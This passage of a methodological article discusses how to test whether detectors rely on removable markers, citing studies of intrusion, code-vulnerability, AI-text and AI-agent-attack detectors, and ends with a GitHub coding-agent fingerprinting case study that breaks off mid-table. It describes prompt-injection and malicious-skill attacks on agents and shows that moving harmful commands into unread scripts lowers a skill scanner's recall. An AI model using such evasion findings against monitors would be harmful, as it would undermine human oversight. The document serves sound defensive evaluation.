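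retraining loss ≈ β(1 − Δ)

The retraining loss shrinks to zero as the features become identical, while the masking loss does not. With two features and β = 1, their exact formulas give a masking loss that rises from 1.41 at Δ = 0 to 1.90 at Δ = 0.9, because overlap also increases the variance in this model. Over the same range, the retraining loss falls from 1 to 0.14. Their simulations suggest that the formulas are also reasonable approximations for random forests.

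In simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), most leave-one-out methods likewise underestimated the importance of two correlated features that contributed equally to the outcome. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that correlation compromises both leave-one-out measures and Shapley values, and that Shapley values take much more computation but offer little extra.

### Two copies of one marker

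Suppose the running example has two markers, A and B, such as a signature line and the link inside it. They always appear together, on 90% of positives and 2% of negatives, and the detector has no other features. Training on A alone, B alone or both gives an accuracy of 0.94, which is 0.44 above guessing.

Because the markers are perfect copies of each other, each gets half of the Shapley credit, or 0.22. Retraining without only A or only B does not reduce accuracy, because the new detector uses the remaining marker. Retraining without both reduces accuracy to 0.50. A developer who left out one feature at a time would conclude that neither marker mattered.

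The masking loss depends on how the trained detector combines the markers. Here masking means setting a marker to "absent" on every item:

| The detector flags items that have | F1, A masked | F1, B masked | F1, both masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three detectors have an F1 of 0.94 before masking. The one that accepts either the signature or the link passes both single-feature tests, but it will miss everything once people turn off the signature, because that also removes the link. The test therefore has to remove both features at once, as it does for any features that fail together.

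A detector with 42 features has 861 pairs of features and more than four trillion subsets, so nobody can test every combination. Grouping features by what a single action can change makes more sense. For a detector of AI coding agents, one group is every feature that comes from the commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a code change.

### What to put in a feature's place

Masking requires a replacement value. Setting a marker to "absent" imitates people deleting it, and setting it to "present" on negatives imitates people adding it where it doesn't belong. Shuffling does some of each, but it can also produce impossible inputs. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example in which the feature density is calculated from size, width and length, so shuffling density alone creates events that could never occur.

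*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes a conditional version of this test that breaks a feature's link with the label but preserves its relationship with the other features. This avoids impossible inputs, but it fails when feature B is a perfect copy of feature A. The replacement value for A is then always the original one, so performance does not drop even for a detector that uses only A. An attacker who could change A without changing B would defeat that detector.

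Instead of deleting features before retraining, some developers shuffle them. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) finds this harmless for one feature, because a random forest rarely splits on noise. But each split is limited to a random subset of the features. If a developer has shuffled many features, some subsets contain only noise and the forest has to split on it, so deleting is better than shuffling for groups of features.

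### A dominant feature that retraining could replace

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) ran a retraining test on detectors of attacks on internet-connected devices. The dataset, CICIoT2023, has 39 features per flow. Tolay removed exact duplicates, which made up 54.8% of the valid flows, so that no test flow had an identical copy in the training data. Tolay then trained XGBoost and a single decision tree on the same five million flows.

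A feature called "Number" dominated XGBoost's built-in importance ranking. Its median was 10 in benign traffic and 100 in attacks. The largest gap between the two classes' cumulative distributions was 0.939, so a single threshold on Number would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. Tolay then retrained both models without it:

| Model and test set | F1 with Number | F1 without Number | Change |
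|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 95% attacks | 0.985597 | 0.985574 | −0.000023 |
| XGBoost, balanced | 0.983653 | 0.983625 | −0.000028 |
| Decision tree, 95% attacks | 0.985424 | 0.984974 | −0.000450 |
| Decision tree, balanced | 0.981056 | 0.981313 | +0.000257 |

Tolay concludes that XGBoost's effectiveness does not materially depend on Number alone. That is true of what XGBoost can learn from this dataset, because the retrained models could use six other features with gaps between 0.74 and 0.86. The conclusion may not hold for the original detector, which could still fail badly if Number changed in the field, and only masking would reveal that.

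The substitutes may also carry the same shortcut. Values of 10 and 100 are suspiciously round and look more like a data-preparation setting than a property of attacks. Tolay says the evidence neither proves nor disproves a leak. If there is a leak, dropping Number would remove its most visible sign but leave the rest of it in place.

### Removing groups of features

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, retrained a detector without whole groups of features. The detector monitors AI agents that can read files, send email and run commands. It looks for attacks that develop over several steps, such as an attacker getting the agent to read a sensitive file and later email it to an outsider. It is an XGBoost model with 42 features in five groups. Session features summarise the interaction's history, such as repeated or refused actions.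 Trajectory features track escalation across steps, such as rising risk.

| Group | F1 without it | Attacks blocked without it | F1 with it alone | Attacks blocked with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.75 | 87% | 0.57 | 62% |
| Session | 0.65 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |
| Tool | 0.77 | 95% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Context | 0.82 | 97% | 0.27 | 33% |
| Trajectory | 0.68 | 76% | 0.76 | 87% |

With all five feature groups, the detector had an F1 of 0.81 and blocked 94% of attacks. Without the trajectory group, F1 fell to 0.68. Yu and colleagues call this the largest drop, but their table shows a larger one, to 0.65, without the session group. Removing the trajectory group did let the most attacks through, raising the share from 6% to 24%.

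The detector performs almost as well with only the session group or only the trajectory group as it does with all its features, so the two groups probably share a good deal of information. If so, removing just one group understates what the detector would lose without both, and the table has no row with both removed.

The data also favour the trajectory group, because Yu and colleagues generated all 12,000 interactions from templates covering four attack patterns and designed several trajectory features to capture those same patterns. One feature counts the steps between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside. Small differences in the table probably mean little, since the full detector's F1 is 0.81 there but 0.76 in the paper's main comparison.

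### Knockout against attribution

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, masked groups of features and checked whether attribution agreed with the results. Their detectors assign one of seven topics to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's response. The detectors' inputs come from the model's internal activations at ten layers. In a layer knockout, they set one layer's inputs to zero, ran the same detector again and measured how much overlap fell. Overlap for a topic is the number of tokens that the detector correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that the detector assigns to it, truly belong to it, or both. They averaged this over topics.

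One detector lost 32.5 points when a single layer was removed. A detector of the same design, with inputs that Mallagundla and Patel chose for how well they separated the topics, lost at most 1.2 points, though it was also more accurate to begin with. Two other detectors make a fairer comparison because their macro F1 scores were close, at 94.3% and 94.0%. Removing the most important layer lowered overlap by 15.1 points for one of them and 2.3 for the other, a difference nobody could have predicted from the F1 scores.

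Each input's attribution was its value multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that input. This worked well *within* a layer. Zeroing the ten highest-ranked features of the most important layer lowered performance by between 0.1 and 10.3 points, while zeroing the ten lowest-ranked lowered it by at most 0.16. Zeroing the highest-ranked features caused the larger drop in all 18 comparisons.

Attribution was less dependable across layers. The method adds up absolute contributions, so a layer with large activations gets a large share of the credit whether or not the detector depends on it. Mallagundla and Patel therefore rank layers by knockout. The same problem could arise when a developer adds up credit over a group of features, at least with this kind of attribution. Knocking out one layer at a time can also mislead, because neighbouring layers probably carry much of the same information.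 Removing either one may cause only a small loss even when removing both would cause a large one.

### A leak that the test score did not show

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* retrained XGBoost on progressively fewer features and tested it on a second network. It used versions of two intrusion datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018, that have identical features, and drew 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack flows from each. None of the feature sets included ports or query identifiers.

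To find suspects, the study screened each remaining feature on its own, fitting a single threshold and using its cut-off of 0.90 for F1, and repeated the screen after each round of removals. This produced three groups of suspects. One was time-to-live, which could identify the sending machine, because different machines had generated the benign and attack traffic in UNSW-NB15. The others were packet lengths and three fields from TCP connections. The screen could not show whether a feature scored well because of attack behaviour or because of the laboratory's equipment, so the study used the second network to decide:

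| Features removed | Features left | F1, same network | F1, other network | Recall, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 0.03 |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 0.01 |
| All three groups | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 0.87 |

F1 on the other network ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, while F1 on the same network changed by 0.0006. A developer who chose by the same-network score would have rejected the only version that worked on the other network. This is the two-marker problem with more features. Whenever the study removed some of the leak, the remaining features still contained enough of it for XGBoost to keep its same-network score.

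The leak evidently extended beyond one or two columns. Removing packet lengths after removing time-to-live even made transfer slightly worse. The study suggests that packet lengths carried useful information about attacks as well as traces of the equipment, but did not test this.

The F1 of 0.81 is probably optimistic, because the study chose the 29 features by how well they performed on that same second network. When the study trained on CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15 instead, those features gave an F1 of only 0.073. Even in the original direction, XGBoost flagged 27% of benign flows. If one flow in a hundred were an attack, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

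The study also compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that it trained to classify flows written out as text. On the same network, their F1 scores were 0.997 and 0.994. On the other network, RoBERTa scored 0.66, slightly worse than flagging every flow, and it wrongly flagged 78% of benign flows. But RoBERTa scored higher than XGBoost, 0.94 against 0.77, when the study shifted the features of attack flows halfway towards the benign average. That test changes up to 23 features at once, so it can expose failures that involve several features together, which masking one feature at a time would miss. However, the study did not show that an attacker could produce real traffic with those values.

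### Matched pairs

Developers can also edit the input instead of a column in a table. This gives them a matched pair, two inputs that differ in the suspect feature and as little else as possible. In the running example, they could run a detector on the 900 marked positives with and without the marker to see whether it is the marker detector or the content detector.

Editing the input also groups some features automatically. Deleting a signature line removes the link in it, shortens the message and lowers the line count, so every feature that depends on the signature changes at once.

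Each security fix produces a natural pair of code samples, one vulnerable and one repaired. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave such pairs to language models and counted a pair as right only if the model flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, but the models got only 6% to 25% of pairs right.

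F1 mostly reflected how often a model flagged both versions in a pair. Its rank correlation with that rate was 0.86, compared with 0.16 for the share of pairs the model got right. On the largest benchmark, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven main models, 0.67, but flagging everything would give the same score. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got 11% of pairs right.

A model that flags each version at random with probability p also gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. For 37 of the 68 models they tested, they could not distinguish the result from zero.

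### Edits that change only the suspect feature

Those results show that the models respond mainly to what the two versions have in common, but they don't show which feature the models use. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected code length in *Mitigating fix reversal*. In the PrimeVul dataset, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Ranking functions by length alone worked about as well as CodeBERT, a language model for code that they had trained as a detector. But repairs usually add code, so a detector that relies on length will tend to rate the repaired version as more dangerous. When a repair lengthened the function by over 15%, CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 25.8% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

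A repair changes both content and length, so Bian and colleagues separate the two effects. Write s(c, L) for the detector's score on content c at length L, with + for the vulnerable version and − for the repaired one:

s(c⁺, L⁺) − s(c⁻, L⁻) = [s(c⁺, L⁻) − s(c⁻, L⁻)] + [s(c⁺, L⁺) − s(c⁺, L⁻)]

The left bracket is the effect of content at equal length, and the right bracket is the effect of length with content unchanged. To measure both effects, the researchers padded the vulnerable version with wordless comments, which do nothing when the program runs, until it was as long as the repaired version.

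Suppose a detector scores the vulnerable version 0.40, the repaired version 0.55 and the padded vulnerable version 0.60. The content effect is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, which is in the right direction. The length effect is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which outweighs the content effect, so the detector wrongly ranks the repaired version above the vulnerable one.

Padding alone raised CodeBERT's score above the alarm threshold for one function that reads ZIP files, though the flaw was still there. Bian and colleagues conclude that length is the main cause of the reversed rankings. However, padding can change more than length, because CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function and the added comments can push real code in a long function past that limit.

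Other edits are less specific. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors of AI-written text on 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. The author and content stayed the same, but the share of documents flagged as AI-written fell by 10.7 percentage points for MAGE and rose by 5.8 points for LastDE+. Both detectors therefore respond to style. Editing changes grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure together, so the experiment doesn't isolate which of these matters. Some of the documents date from after ChatGPT's release and may contain AI text, but the shares moved in the same directions in documents from before the release.

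Edits can also show that a detector does *not* use a suspicious feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It found ten surface patterns that predicted the label in the training data, such as a negation in the second sentence. A language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a classifier as using a pattern if its probability for the associated label fell significantly after the edit.

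By this test, the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa used nine and six of the ten patterns, respectively. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. A one-feature baseline could have made that pattern look like a serious shortcut.

In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred in the same example, the language model removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on the effect of removing any one of them. This makes it harder to tell which pattern a classifier uses, but it isn't a problem for predicting the damage from misuse if people would remove the patterns together anyway.

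## Recall by class and by subgroup

Developers can also look for a dependence without editing any inputs. They split the test set into groups and calculate recall for each group from the detector's existing answers.

### Splitting the counts

Calculating recall by group requires each test item's true class, the detector's prediction and the property that defines the groups. That property can be the kind of attack, the presence of a suspect feature or the class itself. Recall for a class is the share of its items that the detector classifies correctly. For example, the GitHub detector with an F1 of 97.2% has a recall of only 57% for one agent, Claude Code.

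Splitting the marker detector's test set by the marker gives this table:

| | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 900 of 900 | 20 of 20 | 0.98 |
| Without the marker | 0 of 100 | 0 of 980 | none (no flags) |
| All items | 900 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 0.98 |

The overall recall of 0.90 describes neither group, whereas the content detector's recall is 0.90 in both.

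False alarms also need to be split by subgroup. The detector's recall on marked items is 100%, but the second column shows that it also flagged every marked negative. Its precision of 0.98 is therefore just the share of positives among the marked items.

In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to flag malicious skills from their written instructions, then tested it on unseen sources. One source was a synthetic collection in which benign and malicious skills share a template and differ only in their commands. For example, a benign skill might check disk space where its malicious counterpart deletes files. The detector flagged all 90 malicious skills and all 90 benign ones, so its recall was perfect even though it failed to distinguish between the two classes.

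Precision can't be calculated separately for each kind of attack, at least when a detector only answers yes or no, because false positives are harmless items and don't belong to any kind of attack. Developers can instead compare the recall for each kind with the false-positive rate. If the detector flags a kind of attack no more often than it flags harmless items, it isn't really detecting that kind.

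### Small groups

Subgroups are often small, which makes their recall uncertain. If a detector catches 3 of the 15 positives in a subgroup, its recall is 20%. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.2% to 40%, although recall can't be negative. When a detector catches all or none of the positives, the same method gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 15 positives are enough to know the recall exactly.

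Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) writes as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

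Here p is the observed recall, n is the number of positives and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 hits in 15, the interval is (0.328 ± 0.240)/1.256, so the data are compatible with a recall from 7% to 45%.

A small group can still reveal a severe dependence. If a detector caught all of 15 marked positives and none of 15 unmarked ones, the intervals for recall would be 80–100% and 0–20%. Detecting a dependence that lowered recall from 90% to 75% would take a much larger sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 items, and the accompanying software reports no statistics below that. The minimum is only loosely based on simulations, and a developer with nine items can still publish the raw counts.

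Huang and colleagues' detector caught 95.6% of malicious skills from unfamiliar attack families, but its average recall over nine sources was 79.1%. Its misses were concentrated in three small sources. It missed 73% of the 9 malicious skills in one, 45% of the 22 in another and 27% of the 61 in the third. In the smallest source, a single skill changes recall by 11 points. The interval for the nine-source average was 73.6% to 84.5%, so the gap from 95.6% is probably real, even though the figures for single sources are rough.

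These intervals also assume that the items are independent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, repeated trials shared the same prompts, and accounting for this widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1. Malware samples have the same problem, since fifteen malicious packages by one author may provide little more information than one.

### Searching many subgroups

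A developer who checks enough subgroups will probably find one with low measured recall by chance. Suppose a detector's true recall is 90% everywhere, and the developer checks 50 separate subgroups with 15 positives each. Each subgroup has a 5.6% chance of 11 or fewer hits, or a measured recall of at most 73%. The chance that at least one of the 50 has a recall that low is 1 − 0.944⁵⁰, or 94%.

The ordinary Wilson interval for 11 hits in 15 is 48% to 89%, which excludes the true value of 90%. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, Bonferroni, divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of subgroups. With 50 subgroups, z rises from 1.96 to 3.29 and the interval widens to 33% to 94%, which includes 90%. Arawjo warns that this correction is too cautious when the comparisons share items, as overlapping subgroups do.

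It is better to limit the search. If developers already suspect a marker, from an attribution ranking or from knowing how people use it, they can name that one split before looking at the results and need no correction for multiple comparisons. If a wider search turns up a subgroup, that is a reason to collect new examples of it and measure recall again.

### Subgroups nobody has labelled

Developers can split a test set only by properties they have recorded. Important subgroups that nobody has labelled are called *hidden stratification*. When the groups are known, a common summary is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it is lowest. Worst-group recall, calculated the same way, is 0 for the marker detector and 0.90 for the content detector. But the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall below the true lowest value, and worst-group figures can't include unlabelled groups.

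Clustering the test items can reveal unlabelled groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* did this for medical images. It described each image using a general-purpose image model, added the detector's prediction and sorted the images into 15 groups. It formed the groups on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another, which gives some protection against chance findings.

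To check the method, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, both correlated with the disease label, and treated only one as recorded. Splitting the X-rays by the recorded mark missed the larger performance gap that the unrecorded one caused. Splitting them by cluster recovered that gap without any information about either mark.

On real chest X-rays, most clusters had an accuracy of around 90%, but some were below 60%. Splitting the images by recorded patient data found no group that low. A skin-cancer detector had an accuracy of only 5% on one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant images. Even if it missed every malignant image, it must have wrongly flagged about 95% of the benign ones. A search based only on recall for malignant images would not have found these false alarms.

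Clusters are unlabeled, so someone still has to look at the images in each one and work out what they share. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that many methods cluster on the detector's own internal features, although training encourages a network to discard details irrelevant to its task. Using an outside model's features instead partly avoids this problem.

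### Rankings that change with the sample

The most detailed recent breakdown by kind of attack concerns agent skills, which combine written instructions with scripts. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular benign ones. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills with a language model, keeping only those whose malicious behaviour they could confirm by running them in an isolated environment. Real attackers had published another 703, and the remaining 27 came from the test suites of existing tools.

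They tested 12 configurations of skill scanners. These five show the pattern:

| Scanner | F1 | False alarms | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, wild skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 88.6% | 937 | 98.4% | at least 92% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 85.6% | 620 | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | 80.7% | 1,465 | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 43.8% | 82 | 28.7% | 77.2% |
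| VirusTotal | 35.5% | 4 | 21.6% | 87.9% |

The best scanner, Sentry's, flagged almost a quarter of the benign skills. Guo and colleagues also tested tools built for other purposes, and one, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the benchmark. Its recall was therefore 100% for every kind of attack, and its F1 was 66.4%, higher than eight of the 12 skill-scanner configurations.

Recall varied by type of attack. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills that hid malicious code but 74.8% of those that used prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions to the agent. It caught 35.8% of the skills that insert biased or false content into the agent's answers, and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%. Benign skills also contain instructions about what to write, so a scanner has to judge whether the instructions suit the skill's stated purpose. In the paper's results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6%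 of prompt injection attacks and had over 91% recall for every behaviour, although the abstract says that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection.

VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, had one of the lowest recalls on the full benchmark but overtook AI-Infra-Guard on the wild skills. Guo and colleagues explain this by splitting the wild skills by behaviour:

| Behaviour | Wild skills | VirusTotal recall | AI-Infra-Guard recall |
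|---|---|---|---|
| Installing malware | 609 | 99.3% | 72.9% |
| Stealing credentials | 33 | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Sending out private data | 18 | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 15 | 6.7% | 100.0% |

AI-Infra-Guard did better on three of the four behaviours, but the fourth accounts for 87% of the wild skills and so largely determines overall recall. The smallest group has only 15 skills, but that is enough to show a difference between the detectors. VirusTotal caught 1 (Wilson interval 1–30%) and AI-Infra-Guard caught all 15 (80–100%).

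The mix of behaviours doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. VirusTotal's recall for malware installation was 73.3% on the full benchmark, which also includes 220 generated skills of this kind. If both percentages are right, it must have caught only a few of those 220. Antivirus engines rely largely on recognising known files, and the researchers found the wild skills by starting from public reports of attacks. VirusTotal may therefore have done well partly because those skills were already known.

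Guo and colleagues overstate the difference between the two rankings when they describe them as almost opposite. Sentry's scanner caught enough skills in the four behaviours above to guarantee at least 92% recall on the wild set, so it stayed ahead of VirusTotal.

The 703 real attacks are a narrow sample because two accounts published 569 of them, and 247 target cryptocurrency. Recall on this sample is a reasonable guide to how a scanner would handle more of the same campaigns, but a poor guide to how it would handle new ones. For the full benchmark, the researchers chose how many skills of each kind to generate, and attackers may prefer a different mix. The full benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. *MaliciousSkillBench*, which combines skills from 11 sources, found that only 3,430 of the 3,944 malicious skills remained after removing identical copies and those that differed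 only in formatting.

*MaliciousSkillBench* gives its own breakdown by threat. One scanner, SkillFortify, caught 56.6% of all malicious skills and wrongly flagged 45.1% of benign ones. The number of skills in each category is important here:

| Threat | Malicious skills | SkillFortify recall |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 303 | 81.5% |
| Data exfiltration or disclosure | 355 | 73.8% |
| Defence evasion | 34 | 70.6% |
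| Abuse of privileges or tools | 1,013 | 66.9% |
| Running or delivering code | 3,320 | 59.6% |
| Manipulating data or output | 97 | 25.8% |

SkillFortify flagged skills that manipulate data or output less often than it flagged harmless ones, so it apparently can't recognise that threat. The Wilson interval for recall in this category is 18–35%, well below the false-positive rate. For defence evasion the interval is 54–83%, too wide to say whether SkillFortify detects it better or worse than most other categories.

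According to the benchmark, the table shouldn't be read as a pure comparison of threats, because each source supplied a different mix of them. A single source contributed 2,755 of the 3,320 skills that run or deliver code, so SkillFortify's recall on those skills may depend as much on that source as on the threat. A third of the malicious skills had no usable threat label and don't appear in the breakdown.

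### Finding the cause

Low recall in a subgroup shows where a detector fails, but not which feature is responsible. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a detector can perform badly on a subgroup because the subgroup has less accurate labels, is rare, has subtle signs or lacks a shortcut such as a chest drain. Only the last cause involves dependence on a misused feature.

A performance gap between subgroups may come from another property that differs between them. Earlier studies had found that detectors of collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that chest drains were not equally common in the two groups. The performance gap was highly significant in the original data but no longer significant once the researchers balanced the drains, so the drains, rather than differences in anatomy, probably caused much of it.

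Matching the cases also helps when comparing any two groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the same mix of findings and labels from every demographic group, so that a difference in cases isn't mistaken for a difference in the model's behaviour. A developer studying a marker could likewise compare marked and unmarked positives within each kind of attack.

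A detector of AI-written text can do worse on a subgroup for reasons other than the property that defines the subgroup. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, grouped texts by style and calculated F1 for each group. As the proportion of adverbs changed, one detector's F1 fell from 0.4 to 0 for human writing and from 0.6 to 0.3 for machine writing. This detector's 14 features all measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and none measures adverbs, so the proportion of adverbs must be associated with something else that affects the detector.

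The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because F1 depends on the mix of classes in each group. In one range of noun use, all the texts were machine-written, so the detector had no human texts to identify. Recall for each class and the number of texts would have been clearer. The detector was also tested on unfamiliar scientific abstracts, where its overall macro F1 was only 0.53. On text similar to its training data, F1 stayed above 0.5 in every group. Doughman and colleagues suggest that changing the proportion of adverbs could defeat such detectors, but they did not test this by editing texts.

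Huang and colleagues made such edits after all five versions of their detector missed the same 42 malicious skills. Several of these had no clear sign of malice in their written instructions, which suggested that the detector needed the harmful commands in its input. To test this, they used a language model to rewrite 200 malicious skills in two ways. Paraphrasing the sentences but keeping the commands lowered recall only from 96.6% to 96.0%. Moving the commands to a separate script, which the detector doesn't read, lowered it to 67.5%. The second rewrite also made the remaining text sound more neutral, so the missing commands may not account for the whole drop.

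## A case from benchmark to field: detecting AI coding agents on GitHub

AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Devin and GitHub's Copilot write software from plain-language instructions and can submit it to GitHub themselves. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message describing them. To propose commits to somebody else's project, a contributor bundles them into a pull request, which has its own title and description. Some agents submit pull requests from their own accounts, and many add a signature line to their commit messages, such as "Co-authored-by: Copilot". But developers also run agents on their own computers and submit the work under their own names, and they can switch the signature lines off. Project maintainers who restrict AI tools, and researchers who study them, would therefore like a detector that works from the contribution itself.

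### An F1 of 97.2%

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) reported an F1 of 97.2% for identifying which of five agents had written a pull request. The study used 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work. Its detector was an XGBoost model with 41 features covering commit messages, descriptions, code changes and submission time.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share of data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
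|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 64.9% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 14.8% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 14.4% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 4.6% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Ghaleb describes the reported scores as macro averages in the text, but the bottom row of the original table is a weighted average. The headline F1 score of 0.972 is the average of the five F1 scores weighted by number of pull requests, while their unweighted mean is 0.89.

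Claude Code's F1 score barely affects the weighted average. If it had been 0 instead of 0.67 and the other four agents' scores had stayed the same, the average would have dropped by about 0.9 percentage points, to 96.3%. In practice, the detector would assign the missed pull requests to other agents, lowering their precision. If it had labelled every Claude Code pull request as Devin's, the average would have dropped by about 1.3 points and stayed above 95%.

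The actual detector missed nearly 200 of the 458 Claude Code pull requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin. A researcher who used it to count Claude Code's pull requests would get about 320.

The multi-line share had 44.7% of the gain importance. This feature is the fraction of a pull request's commit messages that run to more than one line. The next most important feature, which measures how unevenly a change is spread over files, had 10.1%. Ghaleb also trained a separate detector for each agent, and the multi-line share had 67.5% of the importance for Codex and 48.9% for Devin. Ghaleb took the Codex figure to mean that Codex writes unusually extensive commit messages. Gain can't support that reading, because it doesn't show whether high or low values of a feature point to Codex.

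F1 varied by only 0.1 points across the folds of a five-fold cross-validation. Ghaleb suggested that the features therefore capture stable behaviour rather than quirks of the dataset, but the folds were random samples of the same dataset and would share its quirks. Ghaleb also called for a harder test, training the detector on early pull requests and testing it on later ones.

The data also contained no human pull requests. The detector always names one of the five agents, so if a maintainer ran it on every incoming pull request, it would attribute each human one to an agent. Ghaleb nevertheless proposed using such models to flag likely AI work, and left testing them on human-submitted work for later.

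In January, a careful reader could have found warnings in the low recall for one class, the heavy reliance on one feature, and the absence of humans. But the published results could not show what the multi-line share was measuring.

### A signature line that looks like a writing style

In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) answered this question by removing the signature lines from the same 33,580 pull requests before computing any features. A signature takes up its own line, so it makes a one-line message multi-line. Without signatures, the multi-line share fell from 0.84 to 0.28 for Devin and from 0.55 to 0.02 for Copilot. Signatures therefore accounted for two thirds of Devin's apparent tendency to write multi-line messages and nearly all of Copilot's.

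The order of the steps matters because a developer might delete the signatures from the text that a language model reads but calculate the multi-line share from the original messages. The detector would then still receive information about the signatures, through a feature whose name doesn't suggest any connection to them.

With the signatures removed, Claude Code's messages were the longest, with a median of 231 characters compared with 58 for the next agent. In 74% of its pull requests, the messages had a summary line followed by bullet points. Devin's signature lines had made its commits look more like Claude Code's, which may be part of why the January detector confused the two agents so often.

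The new analysis reversed the January reading of Codex. Ghaleb measured how each agent differed from the others with Cliff's delta, whose sign shows the direction of the difference. It is the probability that a random pull request from the agent has a higher value than a random one from the other agents, minus the probability that it has a lower value. Codex stands out because it writes so little, with a delta of −0.75 for description length, −0.73 for title length and −0.62 for commit message length. The January reading of Cursor was wrong in the same way. Bullet points had been its leading feature, but Cursor uses fewer of them than the other agents do.

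So the January detector probably recognised Codex partly because its messages lacked the extra lines that other agents' signatures added. If Copilot's users switched its signature off, almost all of its messages would be single lines and would resemble Codex's on the feature that mattered most. Other features, such as Copilot's long descriptions, might still separate the two. Ghaleb did not run the old detector on the cleaned messages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

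For Claude Code, the signature caused a more basic problem because it was also the source of the labels. AIDev identifies Copilot and Devin by their accounts, Cursor by the identity attached to its commits, and Codex by its connection to GitHub. Claude Code commits under the developer's own account, so AIDev could identify it only by its signature. The line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" appears in all 458 Claude Code pull requests and in 0.2% of the other agents'. A rule that checks only for that line would have an F1 of about 0.93 for Claude Code on this dataset, compared with 0.67 for the model with 41 features, but that score would only show that the rule matches how the pull requests were labeled.

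The same labelling rule leaves out every Claude Code pull request whose author had turned the signature off. A researcher can delete the signature from the 458 pull requests that have it, but the sample still includes only authors who chose to disclose.

### What survives without the markers

*AgenTag* introduces a detector of the same name, which converts a pull request's text into numbers with a language model, then learns to arrange pull requests so that those by the same agent lie close together. To measure how much the detector depended on markers, Ghaleb removed them in stages, first signature lines, then web addresses and standard templates that name the tool, and finally any mention of a tool's name in the remaining prose. The last stage was deliberately crude and also deleted the word "cursor" where a programmer meant a database cursor.

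| Agent | F1 with all markers | F1 without signature lines | F1 without any markers |
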